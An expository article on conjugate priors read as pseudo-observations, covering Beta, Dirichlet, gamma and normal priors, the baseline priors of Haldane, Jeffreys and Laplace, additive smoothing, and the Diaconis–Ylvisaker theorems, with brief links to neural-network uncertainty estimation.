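# Pseudo-observations: reading priors and neural network uncertainty as counts of data

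## What is a conjugate prior?

In Bayesian statistics, a pseudo-observation is an imagined data point that stands in for prior knowledge. For example, someone who loosely believes that a coin lands heads about three times in ten can express that belief as ten imagined tosses, three of them heads. Pseudo-observations rely on conjugate priors. A prior is conjugate when updating it on data gives a distribution of the same family with different parameters, and in the standard cases those parameters behave like counts. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have trained neural networks to output such counts for each input, treating a large total as a lot of evidence and a small one as ignorance. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on what the counts originally meant in statistics.

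### One coin

Let θ be the unknown probability that the coin lands heads. A statistician expresses what she knows about θ before any toss as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. She then tosses the coin n times and gets s heads and f tails. The probability of that particular sequence, viewed as a function of θ, is the *likelihood* θ^s (1 − θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the integral of that product over all values of θ, so that the total probability is 1. The result is the *posterior*, which represents her knowledge of θ after the tosses. The average of θ over the posterior is the *posterior predictive* probability that the next toss lands heads.

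Thomas Bayes worked on almost exactly this problem in the essay that Richard Price read to the Royal Society in December 1763. As *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) restates it, Bayes wanted to find the probability that θ lies between two chosen values, given n trials and a uniform prior. He had the posterior in closed form, but he could compute that probability only when there were few successes or few failures.

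His posterior belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution, with a and b both positive, has a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Now multiply a Beta prior by the likelihood:

θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1) × θ^s (1 − θ)^f = θ^(a + s − 1) (1 − θ)^(b + f − 1)

The right-hand side again has the shape of a Beta density. A density must integrate to 1, so the shape determines the constant, and we don't need to compute the integral. The Beta(a, b) prior has become a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior.

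The loosely held belief from above can be written as Beta(3, 7), with mean 0.3. After six heads in ten tosses, the posterior is Beta(9, 11), with mean 0.45, and the standard deviation has fallen from about 0.14 to 0.11. The posterior predictive probability of heads, which in general is (a + s)/(a + b + n), is also 0.45. This fraction is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed proportion of heads, with weights in the ratio of a + b to n. Here both weights are ten, so 0.45 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.6. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, remark that the prior's weight in such an average "might be thought of as a prior sample size", usually written n0. With the uniform prior the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2), which Sudderth (2016), in *Conjugate Priors & Bayesian Learning*, describes as adding one to the observed counts. After three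 heads in three tosses, this rule gives a probability of 4/5 for another head, while the observed proportion would give a probability of 1.

### Why the parameters look like data

The tosses enter the calculation only by addition, which means that batches and order make no difference: ten single updates end where one update on all ten tosses ends. It also means that the posterior keeps no record of where its parameters came from. Someone who starts from Beta(3, 7) and sees six heads and four tails arrives at Beta(9, 11). So does someone who starts from the uniform prior and sees eight heads and ten tails. Given only the final distribution, nobody could separate the belief from the tossing, and it is a short step to treating the belief as if it had been tossing all along. (How many tosses a given Beta is worth depends on which prior one takes to contain none.)

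Most priors can't be updated by increasing a pair of numbers. For example, if the statistician's prior is a triangle with its peak at ½, the density after one head is proportional to that triangle multiplied by θ, which is no longer a triangle.

The prior's a and b are called *hyperparameters* to distinguish them from θ, the parameter of the model for the tosses. The pair (s, f) is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that leads to the same posterior as the full data, whatever the prior. For the coin, it leaves out the order of the tosses and the rule for when to stop. Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave an example in *The Early Statistical Years*, a conversation with Fienberg (2008). One experimenter decides on ten trials and gets nine failures and then a success. Another decides to continue until the first success, which comes on the tenth trial. The likelihood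 is the same in both cases, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion, although the standard significance tests of the time gave different answers. A pair of pseudo-counts can therefore hold all the information a Bayesian would keep from a real sequence of tosses, provided the tosses are independent and θ is fixed.

Conjugacy alone is not enough to read a prior as counts of data. Miller points out in *Conjugate priors* that the set of all distributions over θ is conjugate for any model, because it contains every posterior, but that this family is useless. In practice, people reserve the word for families they can calculate with. In a subtler case from Diaconis and Ylvisaker, every Beta density is multiplied by the same positive bounded function of θ, such as the triangle (kept slightly above zero at its ends). The resulting family is closed under updating, and its a and b still go up by the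 number of heads and tails. But the posterior mean of θ is generally no longer a straight-line function of the number of heads, as it is for ordinary Betas, so the prior doesn't average with the data as a block of earlier tosses would. Ordinary Betas can be read as counts because updating adds the observed counts to a and b and also makes the posterior mean a weighted average of the prior mean and the data.

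### More than two outcomes

The Dirichlet distribution generalizes the Beta from two categories to K. It is the conjugate prior for a list of K probabilities θₖ that sum to 1. It has one positive *concentration parameter* αₖ for each category, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms θₖ^(αₖ − 1). If category k is observed Nₖ times, multiplying the prior by the likelihood as before replaces each αₖ with αₖ + Nₖ.

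The sum of the αₖ is the *total count*, S. The mean probability of category k is αₖ/S, and after N observations the posterior predictive probability is (αₖ + Nₖ)/(S + N). For example, a prior of (3, 7, 1) for heads, tails and edge has S = 11. Six heads, three tails and one landing on the edge turn it into (9, 10, 2) with S = 21, so the next toss lands on its edge with probability 2/21. The proportions among the αₖ determine the prediction, and S determines how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The variance of each θₖ is its mean times one minus its mean, divided by S + 1. *How Regular Are Conjugate Exponential Families?* (Müller-Funk and Pukelsheim, 1989) describes how prior weight and sample size add in the same way in the exponential family, a much wider class of models that includes the coin and the die.

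### Where the idea came from

Statisticians had used special cases since at least the nineteenth century. Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School introduced the general theory and the name in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). George Barnard independently developed the same theory and described the distributions as "closed under sampling". A 1961 *Biometrika* paper reported his work, according to the University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (C)*.

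Schlaifer was a classical historian whom the school had asked to teach statistics. According to Fienberg's history of the word "Bayesian", he read the standard authors and concluded that they had missed a businessman's main problem, how to decide under uncertainty. Some objected that the Bayesian alternative was too hard, and he and Raiffa began their book in 1959 partly to answer that objection. Raiffa recalled that they needed the updating to work algebraically, so they looked for priors that matched the form of the likelihood and stayed in the same family after each update.

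In all but a few cases, the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule has no closed form, and neither do the averages one wants from the posterior. The University of Toronto's *Analytically-Tractable Bayesian Models* notes that most of the exceptions involve conjugate priors. Someone working with a desk calculator often could not get an answer without one, and in 1979 Diaconis and Ylvisaker opened their paper by observing that the notion dominated modern Bayesian statistics. But *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* warns that a prior must describe what the experimenter knows as well as make the mathematics work. Pseudo-observations help people choose such a prior, because someone with no opinion about the exponent of (1 − θ) may still have one about how many tosses her hunch is worth.

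Computers later removed most of the original need for conjugate priors. *Bayesian Computing in the Undergraduate Statistics Curriculum* (2020) traces the change through numerical integration methods in the 1980s to a 1990 paper by Gelfand and Smith, which introduced statisticians to Gibbs sampling, a way of drawing random values from a posterior without solving its integrals. Gibbs sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, and *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) dates the impact of these methods on most of statistics to the very early 1990s. Conjugate priors survived as components of larger models. They also need little computation, and a family specified by just K numbers appeals to anyone who wants a network to produce a whole distribution in one pass.

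### Distributions over probabilities

A Beta distribution describes θ, the probability of heads on each toss. A probability distribution over the parameters of another distribution, like this one, is called a *second-order distribution*. Conjugate priors and posteriors are one source of second-order distributions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also lists ensembles, which are collections of separately trained models, and evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs the second-order distribution itself. Averaging over a second-order distribution gives a single first-order prediction but loses information. For example, Beta(3, 7) and Beta(300, 700) both give heads a probability of 0.3, but ten more tosses would shift the first a good deal and the second hardly at all.

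The lost information matters for distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. The sensible probability of heads is ½ both for a coin known to be fair and for one that nobody has tested. With the fair coin, all the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from the toss itself and more tosses would not reduce it. With the untested coin, part of the uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from not knowing θ. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) also uses a coin example, and attributes epistemic uncertainty to having only a finite number of observations.

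If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss is the average of θ(1 − θ), the aleatoric part, plus the variance of θ, the epistemic part. For the fair coin that is ¼ + 0. For an untested coin with a uniform prior it is 1/6 + 1/12, which is also ¼. For any Beta distribution, the epistemic share of the total is exactly 1/(S + 1), where S = a + b, so it is a third for the uniform prior and about a thousandth when S is 1,000. The share depends only on the count S, which partly explains why people want to use a count as a measure of ignorance.

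A common alternative splits entropy instead of variance. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, note recent criticism of it and mainly use variances for the epistemic part. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in the air could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that what is aleatoric in one model may be epistemic in another.

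An ordinary neural classifier cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Its last layer computes one real-valued score per class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into K probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Scores of 2 and 2 give (½, ½), as do 9 and 9, because a constant added to every score cancels in the division. A network might output (½, ½) because it was trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin or because it has seen nothing like the current input, and the output doesn't show which. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes that any predictor that commits to one hypothesis, and through it to one probability distribution, represents only aleatoric uncertainty. A Dirichlet has one more degree of freedom than a softmax output, namely S.

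Training a network to output a distribution usually requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another, most often the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes, it is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance because swapping p and q can change the value. For example, it is 0.51 in natural-log units when p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0.37 when the two are swapped. It also applies to second-order distributions, with an integral in place of the sum. The divergence of Beta(3, 7) from the uniform Beta(1, 1) is about 0.6, and that of Beta(300, 700) is about 2.8, so penalizing this divergence during training pushes the total count down even when the predicted probability stays at 0.3.

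## How many observations is a Beta or Dirichlet prior worth?

Most people who read Beta(3, 7) as data read it as ten tosses, three of them heads, but the algebra is equally consistent with eight tosses, two of them heads. The reading depends on whether the prior's best guess at θ is taken to be its mean or its mode. The mean, a/(a + b), is the proportion of heads in a heads and b tails, which is 3/10 here. The *mode*, the value at which the density peaks, is (a − 1)/(a + b − 2) when a and b both exceed 1. This is the proportion of heads in a − 1 heads and b − 1 tails, which is 2/8 here.

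The mean has the better claim when the aim is prediction, because it is the probability of heads on the next toss. The mode also moves when one changes the scale. (If one plots the density against the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), the peak sits at a/(a + b), so on that scale both readings give a + b.)

### Counting from a baseline

Both totals come from a subtraction. Suppose a statistician starts with a Beta(c, d) prior and tosses a coin. To end at Beta(a, b), she needs a − c heads and b − d tails, or a + b − (c + d) tosses. Her starting point is the *baseline prior*, which she takes to contain no observations. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, point out that anyone who counts a Beta(a, b) prior as a + b observations is implicitly assuming an earlier Beta with c + d close to zero. *Prior distributions*, a chapter in The BUGS Book,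 a guide to the Bayesian software BUGS, calls the starting point a "pre-prior" and the tosses added to it "implicit data".

According to Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, statisticians have three favorite candidates for a prior that adds no information of its own: Haldane's Beta(0, 0), Jeffreys's Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the uniform Beta(1, 1). Counted from each of them, Beta(3, 7) comes to:

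| Baseline prior | Pseudo-heads | Pseudo-tails | Total | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 2.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 0.28 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.25 |

The first row is the mean reading and the last is the mode reading. Starting from Haldane's baseline, s heads and f tails give Beta(s, f), whose mean is exactly the observed proportion. Starting from the uniform baseline, the posterior is the likelihood rescaled, so it peaks at the observed proportion. With Jeffreys's baseline, neither the mean nor the mode matches the observed proportion. Kerman proposes a fourth baseline, Beta(1/3, 1/3), which puts the posterior median almost exactly at the observed proportion, as long as both outcomes have occurred. Measured from Kerman's baseline, Beta(3, 7) is worth nine and a third tosses.

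To see whether any of these priors really contains no information, we can compare what they imply about two future tosses. The uniform prior gives probability 1/3 each to no heads, one head and two heads. More generally, it makes every number of heads in n tosses equally likely. The BUGS Book describes this as a reasonable consequence of not knowing θ. For two tosses, Jeffreys's prior gives 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. As a and b shrink together toward Haldane's prior, the probabilities approach 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the two tosses almost certainly agree.

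A well-known weakness of the uniform prior is that it is uniform on only one scale. The BUGS Book gives the example of someone with "no idea" about θ, who presumably also has no idea about θ², the chance of two heads in a row. But a uniform prior on θ puts half its probability on values of θ² below 1/4. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this conflict by making the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves on average at each value of the parameter. For one toss the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), and applying it to θ² gives an equivalent prior.

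Haldane's prior is flat on the log-odds scale, but it is *improper*, meaning that its density, proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), has an infinite integral. The posterior is also improper until the coin has landed both heads and tails, so three heads in three tosses would not give a usable distribution. Haldane's is the only one of the three priors that gives the observed proportion as the posterior mean.

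Jeffreys came to regard the choice as a convention. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, quote his suggestion that it could be settled "by international agreement", like units of measurement. When the statistician Leonard Savage objected that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys answered, "but who needs a definition?" Kerman likewise sets the default prior's information to zero by convention and counts from there.

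Once a prior is written down, the convention changes only how it is described. Beta(3, 7) becomes Beta(9, 11) after six heads and four tails, whether the prior was counted as ten tosses or eight. But the convention changes the prior itself when someone builds one from real data. Three heads in ten remembered tosses become Beta(3, 7) from Haldane's baseline, Beta(3.5, 7.5) from Jeffreys's and Beta(4, 8) from the uniform, which give probabilities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.33 for heads on the next toss. Kerman complains that statisticians switch baselines without noticing. For a fresh analysis they choose a default with positive parameters, but when they build a prior from an earlier trial they match its mean to the old proportion, which implicitly uses Haldane's prior as the baseline.

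A count can also be negative. Relative to the uniform prior, Jeffreys's prior is worth minus one toss, because adding half a head and half a tail to it gives the uniform prior.

### What the count does to an estimate

To see why the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean m and the observed proportion p, take n0 = a + b and write a as n0·m and s as n·p:

(a + s)/(a + b + n) = (n0·m + n·p)/(n0 + n) = [n0/(n0 + n)]·m + [n/(n0 + n)]·p

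Here n0 and n enter in the same way, which is the main argument for counting from zero. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* derives the same average for the Dirichlet and concludes that the total count measures strength of belief in units of sample size. Morita and colleagues give an example with ten observations of data. A prior worth one observation gets a weight of 1/11, which they find reasonable, while a prior worth 20 gets 2/3 and dominates the result. They also define an effective sample size for priors that have no such formula.

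The variance of θ, m(1 − m)/(n0 + 1), depends on the same two numbers. We can derive it from the chance of two heads in a row. The first head has probability a/n0, and a second head after a first head has probability (a + 1)/(n0 + 1). Their product is the average of θ², and subtracting m² gives the variance. The proportion of heads in N real tosses of a coin with θ = m has variance m(1 − m)/N, so a Beta has the same spread as the proportion from n0 + 1 tosses, one more than its weight in the average. This difference is negligible for a prior worth a hundred tosses, but the uniform prior is worth two tosses by its weight and three by its spread.

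### The rule of succession and additive smoothing

The estimate from the uniform prior, (s + 1)/(n + 2), is Laplace's *rule of succession*. Laplace used it to estimate the probability that the sun will rise again. After n sunrises and no failures, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The rule adds two pseudo-observations in the mean reading, one success and one failure, but none in the mode reading, where the uniform prior counts as zero observations. This difference is probably the most common reason people disagree about whether an estimate contains prior data.

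The BUGS Book notes that the three standard priors differ by at most one implicit success and one implicit failure. With ten events in 100 trials, this makes little difference: the posterior mean is 0.108 from the uniform prior, 0.104 from Jeffreys's and 0.100 from Haldane's. It matters more when events are rare, because the effect of a pseudo-success depends on the number of real successes. For one event in 40 trials, the uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 2/42, nearly twice the observed rate. Kerman calculates the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds the observed 1/40 and gets 0.73 from the uniform prior, 0.57 from Jeffreys's and 0.37 from Haldane's. More trials don't help if the number of events stays at one, and the probability from the uniform prior rises to about 0.74 as n grows.

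With K categories, the same device is called *additive smoothing*. It adds a constant α to every observed count Nₖ and estimates the probability of category k as (Nₖ + α)/(N + αK), which is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior whose concentration parameters all equal α. Laplace's rule is the case α = 1 and K = 2. Simple text classifiers need something like it because they multiply the estimated probabilities of all the words in a message. Without smoothing, one word that never occurred in the training text would make the product zero.

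Smoothing can overwhelm the data, though. Suppose a classifier has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 10,000 words of training text. Adding one to every count adds 50,000 pseudo-observations to the 10,000 real ones, so the prior gets five-sixths of the weight. A word that made up 1% of the training text gets an estimated probability of 0.17%.

### Many categories

The uniform prior over K probabilities is Dir(1, …, 1), which has a total count of K. After ten observations, all of one class, the predicted probability of that class is 11/(10 + K). The same ten observations therefore give a probability of 11/12 with two classes, 11/20 with ten, and 11/1010, or about 1%, with a thousand.

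The word "uniform" is misleading here because the prior is flat over whole lists of probabilities, not over the probability of any one class. Merging categories of a Dirichlet adds their concentration parameters, so the probability of a single class under Dir(1, …, 1) has a Beta(1, K − 1) distribution. For a coin, that is the flat Beta(1, 1). For a thousand classes, it is Beta(1, 999). Under that prior, the chance that a given class has a probability above 1% is about one in 23,000, so ten observations are too few to outweigh it.

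The choice of baseline also matters far more than it did for the coin. With a thousand classes, Dir(1, …, 1) is worth 1,000 observations counted from zero, 500 counted from Jeffreys's baseline of 1/2 per category, and none counted from the uniform baseline. After the ten observations, the posterior is Dir(11, 1, …, 1). Its mode gives the observed class a probability of 100%, but its mean gives that class only about 1%. Describing this distribution only as "ten observations" or only as "1,010 observations" therefore leaves out information a reader would want.

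Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015), in *Overall Objective Priors*, give a starker example, in which three observations fall into a table of 1,000 cells, two in one cell and one in another. Jeffreys's prior adds 1/2 to every cell, so the two occupied cells together get a posterior probability of 4/503, less than 1%, and the 998 empty cells share the rest. The uniform prior, which they call "even worse", gives the occupied cells 5/1003. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, presented the same example at a conference as a reason not to use Jeffreys's rule with many parameters.

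They recommend a prior count of roughly 1/K per cell, which makes the total one for any number of cells. The two occupied cells then have estimated probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.25, and each empty cell has 1/4000. In the example with ten observations of one class, the predicted probability of that class becomes 0.92 with ten classes and 0.91 with a thousand, so the number of classes has little effect.

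The 1/K prior assumes that a few cells hold most of the probability. Before any data, the probability that the second observation falls in the same cell as the first is (1 + α)/(1 + αK). With 1,000 cells, that is about 0.002 for the uniform prior, 0.003 for Jeffreys's and 0.5 for the 1/K prior. The 1/K prior therefore suits someone who expects such concentration, but it would describe a lottery poorly. Datta and Liseo (2015), commenting on the paper, mostly share its view of the example but think its requirements are too demanding for any automatic prior. With three observations and about a thousand parameters, they call the search for a good one "hopeless" and say that some outside guidance is unavoidable. That seems right, since three observations give very little information about how concentrated the other cells are.

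Even the number of categories can be a matter of choice. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If the options are "life" and "no life", equal probabilities give life 1/2. Splitting "no life" into "planets but no life" and "no planets" lowers that to 1/3. Kass and Wasserman don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because scientists usually know which level of detail is meaningful for the question. With one pseudo-count per category, however, the split also raises the prior's total from two to three, so a finer list of options makes the prior stronger.

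### Fractional counts and counts below one

A fractional pseudo-count, such as 0.001, is a weight. A whole head multiplies the density by θ, the probability of heads. Half a head multiplies it by the square root of θ, so two half-heads have the same effect as one head. A fractional count pulls on the posterior mean in proportion to its size.

Fractional counts arise when old data are only partly relevant. Someone who saw three heads in ten tosses of a similar coin might count each toss as half and start from Beta(1.5, 3.5), which has the same mean as Beta(3, 7) and half the weight. Kerman advises this kind of discounting whenever a prior comes from an earlier clinical trial, because trials differ in ways that the raw numbers don't reflect.

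When a concentration parameter αₖ is below 1, the exponent αₖ − 1 is negative, and the density grows without limit as θₖ approaches zero. Beta(1/2, 1/2), for example, is U-shaped, and the formula for the mode gives 1/2, where the density is lowest. The mode reading does not work here, although the mean and the weighted average still do.

Priors with very small counts can give surprising results, however. Beta(0.01, 0.01), for example, is worth a fiftieth of a toss. After a single tail, the probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 0.01/1.02, or about 1%. In one sense this is what a nearly weightless prior should do, since almost all the weight goes to the data. But few people who felt ignorant about a coin would be 99% sure of the next toss after seeing one. Kerman calls conclusions like this "excessively informative". They follow from the shape of the prior, which puts nearly all its probability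 close to 0 or close to 1. Someone who adopts it is confident that the coin almost always lands on the same side, but has no idea which. The variance formula also shows this, because as n0 goes to zero the variance rises to m(1 − m), which is possible only if θ is either 0 or 1.

The same thing happens with the *Dirichlet process*, which extends the Dirichlet from a fixed list of categories to distributions over a continuous range. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* describes its concentration parameter as the "prior number of observations" that belief in the mean is worth. According to *The Dirichlet Process with Large Concentration Parameter*, as that number goes to zero, the process collapses to a single point drawn at random from the prior's mean distribution. A total count near zero thus means that the first observation will determine almost the whole distribution,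 which is different from having no opinion.

A prior can also have a substantial total count but a count near zero in one category. Kerman describes a study in which two of 1,400 patients on placebo had a particular adverse event. A prior built from that result, with its variance deliberately inflated, was Beta(0.042, 29.38), which is worth about 29 patients and only 0.042 events. He then imagined a new trial with the same result, two events in 1,400 patients. Although the trial was nearly 50 times the size of the prior, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeded the observed one was 0.41, close to what Haldane's prior would give after two events in 1,430 patients.

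## Why does the reading work for other distributions, and when does it need two counts?

A record of coin tosses can be read as counts because a Bayesian needs only two numbers from it, the number of tosses and the proportion of heads. Many other models have the same property. If the calls to a switchboard follow a Poisson distribution, the number of hours on record and the average number of calls per hour are all a Bayesian needs from the record to infer the underlying rate. A statistician can therefore write a prior for the rate as if it were the likelihood of an imagined record whose length and average she chooses.

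### The general recipe

These models belong to the *exponential family*. In the simplest case, it consists of distributions whose probabilities or densities have the form

h(x) exp(xη − M(η))

Here η (eta) is the *natural parameter*, h(x) is a factor that doesn't involve η, and M(η) makes the total probability 1. For the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, η is the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and M(η) is −log(1 − θ). The first and second derivatives of M are the mean and variance of x. Some models need several summaries of each observation, such as x and x², and each summary has its own natural parameter. *The Exponential Family* (Blei, 2016) lists the normal, gamma, Poisson and multinomial distributions as members of the family, and Student's t, mixtures and hidden Markov models as distributions outside it.

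Now take n independent observations with average x̄. Multiplying their probabilities adds the exponents, so the likelihood is proportional to exp(n·x̄·η − n·M(η)). To get a prior, we replace n and x̄ with two numbers fixed in advance, n0 and x0:

prior density of η ∝ exp(n0·x0·η − n0·M(η))

Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives

exp((n0·x0 + n·x̄)η − (n0 + n)M(η))

The posterior has the same form as the prior, with count n0 + n and average (n0·x0 + n·x̄)/(n0 + n). So n0 acts as a sample size and x0 as a sample mean.

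Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, gives a reason to prefer such priors besides easy algebra. Updating a flat prior on η (n0 = 0) with real data always gives a distribution of this form, so a conjugate prior expresses uncertainty that data could have produced. A normal prior on the coin's log-odds does not, because its tails shrink faster than any finite number of tosses could make them. Geyer considers this a philosophical defect of normal priors, though he acknowledges that the argument depends on starting from a flat prior.

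Geyer also shows that the imagined data can involve things that don't exist. In his model of volleyball results, each team has an unknown ability, and there is an unknown advantage to playing at home. His prior gives every team one win and one loss against an imaginary team of ability zero. For the home advantage, he imagines two equal teams that played twice, with the home side winning once. It is easy to see how many games went into the prior, but conjugate priors for models like this generally have no simple formula for the normalizing constant, so calculating with the posterior still requires Markov chain Monte Carlo.

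### Why the coin's count is a + b

For the coin, the general recipe gives

exp(n0·x0·η − n0·M(η)) = θ^(n0·x0) (1 − θ)^(n0(1 − x0))

This is a density over the log-odds. To turn it into a density over θ, we multiply by the rate at which the log-odds change with θ, which is 1/(θ(1 − θ)). That lowers the exponents of θ and 1 − θ by one and gives Beta(n0·x0, n0(1 − x0)). So the prior mean a/(a + b) equals x0, and a + b equals n0. Here n0 is the count from Haldane's baseline, which makes Beta(3, 7) worth ten tosses.

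Blei leaves out the change of scale and treats the same expression as a density over θ, which gives Beta(n0·x0 + 1, n0(1 − x0) + 1). Beta(3, 7) is then worth eight tosses with 25% heads, whereas the log-odds version gives ten tosses. Blei also says that, in general, the prior expectation of x is x0. This is true of the log-odds version but not of this one, where Beta(3, 7) has a mean of 0.3 and x0 is 0.25.

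For the coin, the result is a Beta on either scale. Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008), in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, explain that this is unusual. If we treat the formula as a density over the mean of x, the posterior mean is generally not a linear function of the data. The exceptions are six families whose variance is a quadratic function of the mean: the binomial, negative binomial, Poisson, normal, gamma and hyperbolic. For these, changing the scale at most shifts the hyperparameters.

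### Calls per hour and grams on a scale

For a Poisson distribution with rate λ, the natural parameter is log λ and M is λ. The recipe gives a density over log λ proportional to λ^(n0·x0) exp(−n0·λ). Converting this to a density over λ divides it by λ and gives a *gamma distribution*, with density proportional to λ^(k − 1) exp(−tλ), where k = n0·x0 and t = n0. The gamma prior therefore acts like k events in t intervals. Of its two hyperparameters, only t is a sample size, and k is the imagined total number of events.

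Suppose the switchboard's manager has a prior equivalent to six calls in three hours, Gamma(6, 3), with a mean of two calls per hour. She then records 15 calls in four hours. Her posterior is Gamma(21, 7), with a mean of three, which is 3/7 of the prior mean plus 4/7 of the observed rate of 3.75.

If she measured time in minutes, the same prior would count as 180 observations instead of three. Her posterior would not change, because the four recorded hours would also become 240 minutes. But a sample size is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one observation. The number of imagined calls is six in either unit, and it determines the relative uncertainty about the rate. The prior standard deviation is 1/√6, or 41%, of the prior mean.

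Unlike with the coin, the choice of baseline here changes the number of calls but not the number of hours. As the textbook section *3.2 Conjugate prior to exponential family* notes, letting both hyperparameters go to zero gives the improper prior 1/λ, which is flat in log λ. A prior that is flat in λ corresponds to k = 1 and t = 0, or one call in zero hours. Counted from that baseline, Gamma(6, 3) is worth five calls in three hours instead of six.

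For a normal distribution with a known variance σ² and an unknown mean μ, the natural parameter is μ/σ², which is just μ in different units. The recipe gives a normal prior for μ with mean x0 and variance σ²/n0. A normal prior with variance v is therefore worth

n0 = σ²/v

observations. The mean and the mode coincide, and a prior that is flat in μ is also flat in the natural parameter, so the two readings of the coin's count have no counterpart here. Unlike a Beta's, the prior's spread also matches its weight exactly, because σ²/n0 is the variance of an average of n0 real observations.

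A cook believes that a bag weighs 500 grams, with a standard deviation of 5 grams, and her kitchen scale's readings have a standard deviation of 10 grams. Her belief is worth n0 = 100/25 = 4 readings. After twelve readings that average 508 grams, her posterior mean is (4 × 500 + 12 × 508)/16 = 506 grams, with a standard deviation of 10/√16 = 2.5 grams. If the scale's standard deviation were 1 gram, the same belief would be worth 1/25 of a reading. So n0 depends on the source of data as well as the belief, and a more precise source makes the same belief worth fewer observations.

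### What Diaconis and Ylvisaker proved

The recipe doesn't guarantee that the prior has a finite integral or that x0 is the prior's expectation of x. It also doesn't rule out a quite different prior that averages with the data in the same way. Diaconis and Ylvisaker settled these questions in 1979 for a large class of models. They assumed that the *natural parameter space*, the set of values of η for which M(η) is finite, is open, meaning that it includes none of its boundary.

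Their theorem on propriety uses the range between the smallest and largest possible observations, which is 0 to 1 for the coin, everything above 0 for the Poisson and the whole real line for the normal. The prior is proper if n0 is positive and x0 lies strictly inside that range. If M is also finite for every η, as it is in these three models, no other values of n0 and x0 give a proper prior. For the coin, this excludes an imagined sample of only heads.

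In some other models, n0 and x0 can both be negative. Suppose we count the tails before the first head, and let q be the probability of tails. The natural parameter is log q, which is always negative, and the recipe gives a Beta(n0·x0, n0 + 1) distribution for q. With n0 = −1/2 and x0 = −2, this is Beta(1, 1/2), an ordinary distribution that would have to count as minus half an observation with an average of minus two tails. Diaconis and Ylvisaker mention this model as a case where n0 can lie between −1 and 0. They add that when n0 is negative, the Bayes estimate has infinite expected squared error.

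Next, they proved that the prior expectation of the mean of x is x0 whenever n0 is positive and x0 lies inside the range. With a single natural parameter, the proof is short. Let f(η) be the unnormalized prior, exp(n0·x0·η − n0·M(η)). Its derivative is

f′(η) = n0(x0 − M′(η)) f(η)

where M′(η) is the mean of x. Since f falls to zero at both ends of the parameter space, the integral of f′ is zero. The average of x0 − M′(η) under the prior must then be zero as well, so the average of M′(η) is x0. The posterior has the same form, so the same argument makes its expectation the weighted average of x0 and x̄. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this property "posterior linearity".

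Diaconis and Ylvisaker called this result part of the subject's folklore. Actuaries had used linear predictions of this kind since 1920 under the name *credibility theory*, and W. S. Jewell had recently published a full proof for one dimension.

The converse also holds if the possible observations include a whole interval and the prior isn't concentrated on a single point. If a statistician who sees a single observation x estimates the mean as ax + b, with the same a and b for every x, then her prior must be conjugate, with n0 = (1 − a)/a and x0 = b/(1 − a).

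To see why, let g(η) be her prior density multiplied by exp(−M(η)). Her rule requires that, for every x in the interval,

∫ (M′(η) − ax − b) exp(xη) g(η) dη = 0

Since x·exp(xη) is the derivative of exp(xη) with respect to η, integrating by parts turns this into

∫ exp(xη) [(M′(η) − b) g(η) + a·g′(η)] dη = 0

An integral of this type can vanish for a whole interval of x only if the expression in square brackets is zero everywhere. That gives a differential equation whose solution is g ∝ exp((bη − M(η))/a). Multiplying by exp(M(η)) to recover the prior gives exp((b/a)η − ((1 − a)/a)M(η)), which is the conjugate form. (The published proof takes a longer route that doesn't assume the prior has a density.)

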